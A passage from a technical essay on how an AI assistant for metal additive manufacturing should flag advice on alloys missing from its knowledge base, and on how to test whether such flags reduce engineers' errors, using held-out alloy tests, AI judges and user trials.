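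In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the explanations sounded. When they analysed only the explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers' judgements came closer to the models' accuracy for all three models. Readers also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for that improvement was very strong in two comparisons, with Bayes factors above 100, and moderate in the third, at 6.48. A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. But the researchers picked out the matching explanations afterwards, so the experiment did not quite test an assistant that adjusts its wording as it answers.

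They also found that longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A developer should therefore keep a flagged answer short.

Engineers may react differently from the people in these studies. Kim and colleagues chose questions that they didn't expect participants to be able to answer unaided. An engineer with ten years of experience in steel already has opinions about pores, and may be more likely than a novice to ignore a hedge but also more likely to catch errors.

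### Disclaimers, labels and confirmations

A general disclaimer under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes", is the simplest warning to add, but it is nearly useless for this purpose because the engineer sees the same words under a tested remedy for 316L and a guess about AlSi10Mg.

Labels on individual statements can separate the two, even within one answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested a similar approach with 30 programmers who used AI code suggestions. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the parts they would probably have to edit were highlighted. Highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting. By analogy, a defect assistant should label the claims that an engineer needs to check, such as a cause or a temperature inferred from another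 alloy. The model's own probabilities may not identify these claims.

Labels multiply, and people stop noticing warnings they see often. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

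Medicine has the most experience with professionals who see warnings all day. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of prescribing software in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those decisions were probably right, since an alert can be irrelevant to the patient. But people who see many irrelevant alerts also learn to click past the ones that matter.

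In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues studied what drives alert fatigue among 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and by another 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. However, responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. At least in that setting, volume and repetition therefore seem to reduce acceptance more than familiarity alone does. A developer can control both the number of warnings and how often they repeat.

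For a defect assistant, this suggests putting all the inferred claims in one marked block instead of attaching a warning to each sentence. If an engineer asks five questions in a row about AlSi10Mg, the full warning could appear once, with a short marker on the later answers. The full warning should reappear when the engineer moves from asking about causes to asking for a production setting. False warnings also add to the number engineers see, and they can easily outnumber correct ones when few questions fall outside the knowledge base.

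The strongest option is to require confirmation before anyone can apply a setting. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a close equivalent in a randomised trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*. The software made it very difficult to prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously together. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

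A delay usually does less harm in a workshop than in a hospital. Even so, it makes sense to require confirmation only when a setting from the assistant's general knowledge is about to go into a build file, and not for explanations or test tracks. Asking the engineer to enter the reference number of a test track is probably better than asking for a click on "OK", which soon becomes automatic. This is a judgement, because the trial didn't compare different kinds of confirmation.

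### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers often build assistants on a general-purpose model that its maker has already trained to express uncertainty in a certain way. OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked its models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could be costly or dangerous. By default, models were to use ordinary conversational language, with no percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. They were to give doubtful quantities as round numbers or ranges, such as "roughly 600 mm/s" instead of "612 mm/s". They could put a qualifier beside the doubtful part or at the end of the answer.

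That version also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

The order is sensible, but whether to answer a particular question also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which the developer has to specify.

OpenAI has since revised the document. It published the current version on 29 October 2026 and, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, described it as organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also removed much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older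 one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He notes that guidelines, the category that included the 2025 passage on uncertainty, are still weak defaults that context can override.

Models also don't follow the document perfectly. In OpenAI's compliance tests, which predate the document's latest version, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). A developer who wants specific wording for flags should therefore put the rule in the assistant's own instructions or have the software write the flag.

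In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A confident-sounding guess about AlSi10Mg would breach this standard, and so would a disclaimer that casts doubt on a remedy with good evidence behind it. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to placate people or avoid controversy.

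Another of its standards is that Claude should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or misleading implication. If a workshop buys a curated assistant because people have checked its knowledge base, an answer from general knowledge that isn't labelled as such arguably creates a false impression even when it is correct. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the document.

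Neither company can know what a particular workshop's knowledge base contains. Their training can make a model express uncertainty more openly, but the developer still has to supply information about where each statement came from.

### Three answers about the same crack

Suppose a workshop's assistant covers the nickel alloy IN718 but not IN738. An engineer has printed brackets in IN738, found cracks in them after stress relief, and asks how to prevent more. The three answers below are invented for comparison and are not advice.

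The first has no flag:

> The cracks come from residual stress. Heat the parts slowly to 1,065 °C, hold them there for 90 minutes and let them cool before cutting them off the plate. Reducing the laser power by 10% should also help.

The temperature and time are typical of stress relief for IN718, so the advice would look familiar to anyone who has printed that alloy. The answer includes no warning that IN738 contains much more aluminium and titanium, which makes it prone to strain-age cracking, or that heating it slowly gives the hardening particles more time to form.

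The second is vaguely hedged:

> I am moderately confident in this answer. The cracks probably come from residual stress. You could try heating the parts slowly to around 1,065 °C for 90 minutes, and perhaps reducing the laser power a little. Results may vary, so you may want to consult an expert.

This might make the engineer hesitate, which is an improvement. But the hedges cover every claim equally, even though stress almost certainly contributes to the cracking and the heating schedule is the dangerous part. The engineer also can't tell that the schedule is for another alloy, or what to ask the expert.

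The third is specific:

> **The knowledge base has no tested data on IN738.** It covers IN718, a different alloy, so both causes given here are inferred from general knowledge. If the cracks formed during stress relief, the alloy may have hardened before its stress relaxed (strain-age cracking). If they formed during printing, the metal may have torn while it was partly liquid (hot cracking). IN738 has more aluminium and titanium than IN718 and hardens faster when heated, so a treatment that is safe for IN718 could crack it. **Don't heat any more parts yet.** Section two or three unheated ones and check them for cracks under a microscope. Send the results to a materials specialist before changing any settings.

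The test works because any crack in an unheated part must have formed before stress relief. Finding no crack is weaker evidence, because a few sections can easily miss a small one. Cracks can also start during printing and grow in the furnace, in which case both explanations are partly right. This is one reason the answer recommends showing the results to a specialist instead of offering a remedy for each outcome.

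Some features of this answer have experimental support, though none of it comes from engineers dealing with printed metal:

| Feature | Basis |
|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty at all | Evidence: fewer wrong answers accepted in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment |
| Avoiding "moderate confidence" | Partly evidence: similar phrases led to quite different reliance in Zhou and colleagues' study |
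| Stating the two causes more firmly than a guess at a remedy | Partly evidence: Steyvers and colleagues' results on matching wording to confidence |
| Marking the inferred claims | Partly evidence: the highlighting study with programmers |
| One warning block instead of many labels | Partly evidence: the studies of medical alerts |
| Naming the missing alloy | Judgement |
| Giving the reason the inference might fail | Judgement |
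| Naming the next test | Judgement about the wording; the test itself follows from how the cracks form |
| Leaving out a percentage | Judgement, because there are no calibration data for IN738 |

The reason for failure is the feature most likely to have an unwanted effect. It should help an engineer who knows some metallurgy, because it identifies the property to check. But a well-informed paragraph about aluminium and titanium also makes the assistant look knowledgeable, so the engineer may trust the two inferred causes too much. Kim and colleagues point out that explanations meant to reduce overreliance have sometimes increased it. Microsoft gives a similar warning in its design guidance and advises developers to test such measures with intended users. A workshop could do this by showing some engineers the answer with that paragraph and others the answer without it, then asking what they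 would do next.

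## Testing whether the caution is warranted

Flagging general-knowledge answers makes sense only if advice is worse on uncovered alloys, the flag marks the worse advice, and engineers make better decisions when they see it. Any of these could be false. A model's training data may cover AlSi10Mg so well that the records missing from the knowledge base hardly matter. A flag may correctly identify an answer's source but poorly predict its quality, and engineers may ignore even an accurate flag.

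| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Advice is worse on uncovered alloys | The 95% interval for the rise in harmful errors when an alloy's records are missing lies entirely below five percentage points |
| The flag marks the worse advice | Flagged answers contain harmful errors about as often as unflagged ones |
| The flag improves what engineers do | Engineers who see it adopt as many wrong remedies as engineers who don't, or reject so many right ones that the workshop loses money overall |

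A harmful error is advice that would ruin a build, hide a flaw or hurt someone if an engineer followed it. The five-point limit is a judgement, and a workshop that makes flight parts would want a lower one. If the test finds no difference, the claim about uncovered alloys could still be true, because a small test can easily miss a large effect.

### What published scores leave open

Shahriar and Rahman's score of 0.808 measures how well defect labels match those in the literature, so it doesn't cover remedies or alloys missing from the knowledge base. Awan and colleagues used ten questions about one alloy. They took the defect labels from the retrieved passages rather than the written answers, so their recall of 0.9667 doesn't depend on what Mistral-7B wrote.

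AgentAM withheld its steel numbers in all 25 runs about other alloys, but nobody checked whether its other advice in those runs was right. Its verdicts on 316L steel also need a physical check, and Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani call a comparison with measured tracks the most important next step. They compared the verdicts with simulations classified by the same geometric rules, and the result depends on the thresholds in those rules. Moving the keyhole threshold from a depth-to-width ratio of 1.0 to 1.5 increases the defect-free share of the map from 6% to 29%.

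*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models, now old, would decline to answer more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered outright. It counts communicating uncertainty or caveats as abstaining, so an answer that recommends a bad scan speed with a caveat might count as a success. The benchmark also can't show whether the advice a model withheld would have been wrong.

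### The held-out alloy test

A held-out alloy test removes a known alloy's records from the knowledge base and scores the advice the assistant then gives on that alloy. A developer could run it as follows:

1. Choose about 23 alloys that the knowledge base covers well, from several families, including some that are rare in the literature.
2. Write about 15 questions per alloy from cases where someone printed parts and found out what worked. Include explanations, inspections, settings and later treatments in roughly the proportions that engineers ask about.
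3. Fix the model version, the instructions and the threshold for the flag. Do any tuning on spare alloys that are not in the test.
4. Put every question to the assistant with the alloy's records present and again with them removed. Then put it to the same model with no knowledge base at all.
5. Delete flags, references and anything else that reveals the condition, shuffle the answers and have specialists grade them.
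6. Print coupons to check a random sample of the grades.

Jang and colleagues took similar precautions with their perovskites. In their strictest test, they chose settings using two chemical families and measured performance on the other four. They also checked that no compound's organic component appeared in both the training and test sets. *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (2026) also draws test questions from separate groups of data, for tasks that include laser melt-pool geometry. Both studies predict properties, so neither replaces a test of remedies.

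**Removing the records** requires searching beyond one folder, because the answer may also be in papers that compare several alloys or in entries filed under another name for the alloy. An alloy's numbers can also appear in another alloy's entry, as Inconel 718's keyhole threshold does in AgentAM's rules for 316L. The software should search for every synonym before the test starts and again in the passages it retrieves during the test.

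Scoring each alloy with and without its records keeps differences in difficulty between alloys from being mistaken for an effect of coverage. Suppose harmful errors occur in 25% of answers about the crack-prone alloy 7075 and 4% of answers about 304L steel, even with full records on both. Comparing covered 304L with uncovered 7075 would then show a 21-point gap even if coverage made no difference.

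The assistant may refer a question when the records are missing, which leaves no advice to grade. During the test, the developer should record the decision to refer but make the assistant answer anyway, to see whether the referral would have prevented a mistake or withheld good advice.

Rare alloys matter in this test because deleting an alloy's records from the knowledge base doesn't remove what the model learned about it in training. If deleting the records on a well-known alloy like AlSi10Mg did almost no harm, that result would be a poor guide to an experimental alloy like CoCrFeNiCu. The best test cases are a workshop's own unpublished builds, provided nobody has used them to train a model. Even then, the test probably understates the problem, because curated alloys tend to be better documented than uncurated ones.

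Testing the model without a knowledge base shows whether records on other alloys help or mislead it. Suppose the harmful-error rate is 5% with the alloy's records, 15% without them and 10% for the model alone. Removing the alloy's records then raises the rate by ten points, and five of those points come from the remaining records, perhaps because the model applies steel passages to aluminium. In that case, withholding the steel passages would prevent errors that a flag would only warn about.

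Specialists should grade correctness and severity separately. For severity, they might use 0 for no harm, 1 for wasted time, 2 for a ruined build and 3 for a hidden flaw or a danger to people, and count grades 2 and 3 as harmful. They should also record whether each answer was specific enough to use, because an assistant could achieve a low error rate by giving only vague advice such as "adjust the laser settings". Two specialists should grade each answer independently, with a third settling disagreements.

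**Printed coupons** provide a check on the specialists. For each sampled answer that proposes a setting, the workshop prints coupons with the original setting, the assistant's remedy and the remedy known to work, without telling the operator which is which. If the known remedy fails on this printer, the case doesn't count. *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026) describes some precedent in plastics. The developers of an earlier system, LLM-3D Print, tested printed samples mechanically, and those made with the system withstood a peak load up to five times as high as those made without it.

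Forty sampled answers give only a rough check. If the coupons confirmed 36 of the 40 grades, the specialists' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. Coupons also can't test advice about powder handling, and nobody should print from advice that a specialist considers dangerous.

### How many alloys the test needs

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates:

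n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent answers in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell a harmful-error rate of 5% from one of 15%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 138

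Answers about the same alloy are not independent, however. If the model has the wrong idea about how 7075 cracks, it will probably get several of the 15 questions wrong. The design effect corrects for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of questions per alloy and ICC is the intra-alloy correlation, which runs from 0 (answers on the same alloy are no more alike than others) to 1 (they all succeed or fail together). With 15 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.4. The test then needs about 331 answers per group, which means 23 alloys and 345 answers.

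Asking more questions about each alloy is a poor substitute for adding alloys:

| Questions per alloy | Design effect | Answers needed per group | Alloys needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 194 | 39 |
| 15 | 2.4 | 332 | 23 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 539 | 18 |

Even with unlimited questions per alloy, the test would need 14 alloys. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, so at 15 questions per alloy the test could need 10 to 35 alloys. A pilot with a few alloys would narrow that range.

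If the covered and uncovered groups used different alloys, the developer would need 23 for each, or 46 in all. Using the same alloys in both roughly halves this, and pairing the answers can reduce it further. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question whenever two systems answer the same ones. For answers that are either harmful or not, the number of questions becomes

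n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (b + c − d²) / d²

where b is the share of questions with a harmful answer only when the records are missing, c is the share with a harmful answer only when they are present, and d = b − c. If b is 12% and c is 2%, the difference is still ten points, but the test needs only about 102 questions before the design effect and 17 alloys after it.

That assumes the correlation stays at 0.1, which it may not. Pairing removes differences in difficulty between alloys, but missing records may harm answers on some alloys much more than on others. The model could do nearly as well as before on 304L, because records on 316L remain, but much worse on copper. The answers would then remain correlated within each alloy, and the saving could disappear.

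Asking each question several times has limited benefit. In Miller's worked example, asking twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times halves it, but no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the behaviour being tested. The assistant should be tested at the temperature engineers will use.

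Naqvi and colleagues point out that 80% power reflects a convention in which a false alarm is four times as serious as a missed effect. The opposite may be true here, because a developer who misses a real effect may drop a flag that was preventing ruined builds. Raising the power to 90% takes 184 independent answers, or 30 alloys before any saving from pairing. A workshop with records on eight alloys can still run the test, but without the saving from pairing it would reliably detect only a jump from 5% to about 24%.

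### Measuring the difference and the flag

Suppose the developer tests 23 alloys with 15 questions each and gets these invented results:

| | Records present | Records removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 345 | 345 |
| Harmful answers | 17 | 52 |
| Flagged answers | 14 | 311 |
| Harmful answers with a flag | 1 | 47 |

The main result is the **difference in harmful-error rate**:

difference = harmful rate with records removed − harmful rate with records present

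The difference is 52/345 − 17/345, or 10.1 percentage points. It needs a confidence interval that allows for the grouping of questions by alloy. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software with two relevant tools. McNemar's test compares the number of questions the assistant got wrong only without the records to the number it got wrong only with them. A cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole groups at random, here alloys, and recalculates the difference to see how much it varies.

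The choice between them can change the conclusion. Suppose 41 questions got a harmful answer only with the records removed and six only with them present. Treating the questions as independent gives an interval of about 6 to 14 points, entirely above the five-point limit. With an intra-alloy correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 4 to 16, so the effect might be too small to matter. Such overconfidence seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

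The flag has two error rates of its own:

sensitivity = flagged uncovered answers ÷ all uncovered answers

false-flag rate = flagged covered answers ÷ all covered answers

In the example, these rates are 311/345 (90%) and 14/345 (4%). They measure whether the flag is right about coverage. To find out whether it also marks worse advice, the developer has to compare harmful errors in flagged and unflagged answers. Of the 325 flagged answers, 48 are harmful (15%), compared with 21 of the 365 unflagged ones (6%). The flag does mark worse advice, but 85% of the flagged answers would do no serious harm, so an engineer who rejected every flagged answer would discard many good ones.

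**Error against share answered** shows what the workshop would gain by referring flagged questions:

share answered = questions answered ÷ all questions

error = harmful answers given ÷ questions answered

If the assistant answers every question, 10% of its answers are wrong. If it refers every flagged question, it answers 53% of the questions and 6% of those answers are wrong. Referring the same number of questions at random would leave the error rate at about 10%, so the four-point drop is due to the flag. A developer whose detector produces a score can repeat this at different thresholds and plot the results as a curve. Half the answers in the test are about uncovered alloys, so the developer should reweight these rates to match the share of such questions in the workshop.

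The **Brier score** measures how good a predicted probability is:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted chance that an answer is harmful, and y is 1 if it turns out to be harmful and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose 5% of answers about covered alloys and 15% of answers about uncovered ones are harmful, with equal numbers of each. Predicting 10% for every answer scores 0.0900. Predicting 5% or 15%, depending on coverage, scores 0.0875, an improvement of less than 3%. So even when missing records triple the rate of harmful answers, knowing that they are missing does little to predict whether a particular answer is harmful. A better prediction would also need to use the type of advice, the alloy family and perhaps the model's own confidence.

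### Checking an AI judge

Grading the answers to 345 questions in three conditions would take two specialists over 170 hours in total if each spent five minutes on every answer. Many developers will want a language model to do most of the grading, which is reasonable if specialists grade a random sample without seeing the model's grades.

Automated checkers can disagree widely. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) describes two that checked the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search service. One marked 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Both found the highest rate in finance, so a checker may be better at comparing groups than at measuring absolute rates. But comparisons can fail too. The gap between Mohammadi's two models disappeared with a different checker.

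Agreement between a judge and a specialist is easy to overstate when most answers get the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters of AgentAM's answers agreed on 95.6% of 250 runs, but most runs passed, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.78. Both raters were also copies of the same language model, so they may have missed the same errors.

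Mohammadi compared an automated judge with blind hand labels in three rounds of 30 items. Agreement (kappa) was 0.89 in the first round. It fell to 0.45 after the grading rules included a category for answers that add an unsupported claim to a supported one. In that round, the human labeler was wrong in five of the 12 disagreements. A developer should repeat the check whenever the grading rules change, and have more than one specialist label the items.

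Standard measures of faithfulness can also penalise an assistant for admitting that it lacks information, which is what a flag is supposed to make it do. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, which scores how much of an answer its source supports, on 20 answers. All of them lost marks, including five with no unsupported claims, partly because RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A defect assistant would lose marks for the same reason if it admitted that it had no records on AlSi10Mg.

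If the judge's error rates are known, the developer can correct for them:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

where h is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develop fuller versions of this idea, combining a small set of human grades with a much larger set from a judge.

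Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 10% of harmless ones as harmful. True harm rates of 5% with the records and 15% without them will appear as 13.5% and 20.5%, and the formula recovers the true rates. But the judge may have no better information about a rare alloy than the assistant has. If it catches only 40% of harmful answers when the records are missing, the true 15% rate will appear as 14.5%. The observed gap shrinks from seven points to one, and the developer may wrongly conclude that missing records do no harm.

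To avoid this, specialists should measure the judge's errors separately for covered and uncovered alloys. Giving the judge the held-out records to grade from should also help, as should using a judge from a different company than the assistant's model. The judge can also pass difficult answers to a specialist. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes how to use human-graded examples to set the threshold for passing answers on, so that the error rate among the answers the judge does grade probably stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the examples, so the examples need to include uncovered alloys.

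### A trial with engineers

Testing whether engineers act on a flag requires a separate trial, which can use the graded advice from the held-out test. Each engineer might work through 24 cases, six of them with wrong remedies. A higher share of wrong remedies would give more data per engineer, but it could also lead engineers to distrust all the advice.

Random assignment puts each engineer in one of three groups, all of which see the same advice:

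- **No flag.** The engineer sees only the advice.
- **General disclaimer.** "AI can make mistakes" appears under every answer.
- **Specific flag.** Answers that the assistant identifies as uncovered name the missing alloy and the next test to run.

The trial should randomise engineers rather than individual answers. An engineer who has seen flags on some answers may take the absence of a flag as an endorsement, and a trial that showed each engineer both conditions would hide this effect.

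For each case, the engineer chooses whether to use the remedy in a full build, test it first, ask a specialist or reject it. The main measures are

wrong remedies adopted = wrong remedies put straight into a full build ÷ all wrong remedies shown

right remedies rejected = right remedies rejected ÷ all right remedies shown

The trial needs to count both wrong remedies adopted and right remedies rejected, because a flag that scared engineers into rejecting every remedy would get a perfect score on the first measure. Testing a right remedy before adopting it doesn't count as rejecting it, but the trial should record how often this happens because the extra tests cost money.

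Suppose engineers adopt 50% of wrong remedies without a flag and 35% with a specific flag. Detecting that difference requires 167 independent decisions per group. If each engineer judges six wrong remedies, and the correlation between one engineer's decisions is 0.1, the trial needs 42 engineers per group, or 126 across three groups. Few workshops employ that many, so several companies would probably need to run the trial together. A single workshop could still run a pilot to find out whether engineers read and understand the flag. Naqvi and colleagues warn against using the effect seen in a pilot to set the size of the full trial.

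Three groups allow three comparisons, and each adds a chance of a false positive. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for every possible comparison. The researchers should therefore name the main comparison in advance. Comparing the specific flag with no flag tests whether it works, while comparing it with the disclaimer tests whether the specific wording is worth the extra effort.

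To decide whether the flag is worthwhile, the developer can put both measures into one formula:

net gain per answer = q × (fall in wrong remedies adopted) × L − (1 − q) × (rise in right remedies rejected) × R

where q is the share of remedies that are wrong, L is the cost of adopting a wrong one and R is the cost of rejecting a right one. Suppose 15% of remedies are wrong. The flag reduces the adoption of wrong remedies by 15 percentage points and increases the rejection of right ones by 10, and each needless rejection leads to a $300 referral. If a wrong setting ruins a $9,000 build, the flag gains about $177 per answer. If it wastes a $250 set of test tracks, the flag loses about $20 per answer. The same flag can therefore be worth having on production settings and not on test tracks.

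Decisions in a simulation may differ from decisions with real metal, since rejecting good advice has no consequences for the participant. Comparing the first and last few cases would give an early indication of whether engineers are getting used to the flag, but 24 cases can't show what happens after a year. Researchers could measure long-term effects by randomising the flag's wording in daily use, but they should never plant wrong advice in a real build.

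### What to do with the results

A single average could lead to the wrong policy. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had almost identical average scores on the MatScope alloy tasks, 67.2% and 67.7%, but Dong and colleagues found that their scores on individual tasks differed by an average of 8.87 points. Similarly, missing records might make advice on settings much worse without affecting explanations. Developers should therefore report results by type of advice and by how much has been published on the alloy. These breakdowns need much more data, because showing that the effect differs between two equal halves of the test takes about four times as many answers as showing an overall effect of the same size.

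If missing records make no practical difference to a class of advice, the developer can drop the flag from that class. Engineers would then see fewer warnings, which should make them more likely to notice the rest. The assistant can still record the source. The developer should repeat the test after changing the model, because the change may justify dropping more flags or require restoring some.

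| Result | Policy it supports |
|---|---|
| Missing records make all types of advice worse, and the specific flag reduces wrong remedies adopted at an acceptable cost | Flag every general-knowledge answer, and use the cost rule to decide which questions to refer |
| Missing records make settings worse but not explanations | Flag settings and drop the flag on explanations |
| Missing records matter for rare alloys but not for well-known ones | Keep the flag for rare alloys, and drop it for well-known ones in the classes of advice tested |
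| Errors are equally rare with and without the records | Drop the flag for that class of advice |
| Errors are equally common with and without the records | Warn about covered answers too, and correct the knowledge base or the way the model uses it |
| The assistant does worse without the alloy's records than the same model with no knowledge base | Stop passing records on other alloys to the model |
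| Missing records make advice worse, but flagged answers are no worse than unflagged ones | Improve the coverage record and the detector before working on the wording |
| The flag marks worse advice, but engineers adopt just as many wrong remedies | Reword the flag, require a test before a full build or refer more questions |
| Engineers reject so many right remedies that the flag loses money | Limit the flag to the doubtful claims and to uses where an error is expensive |
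| The intervals are too wide to tell | Keep the flag for now and test more alloys |
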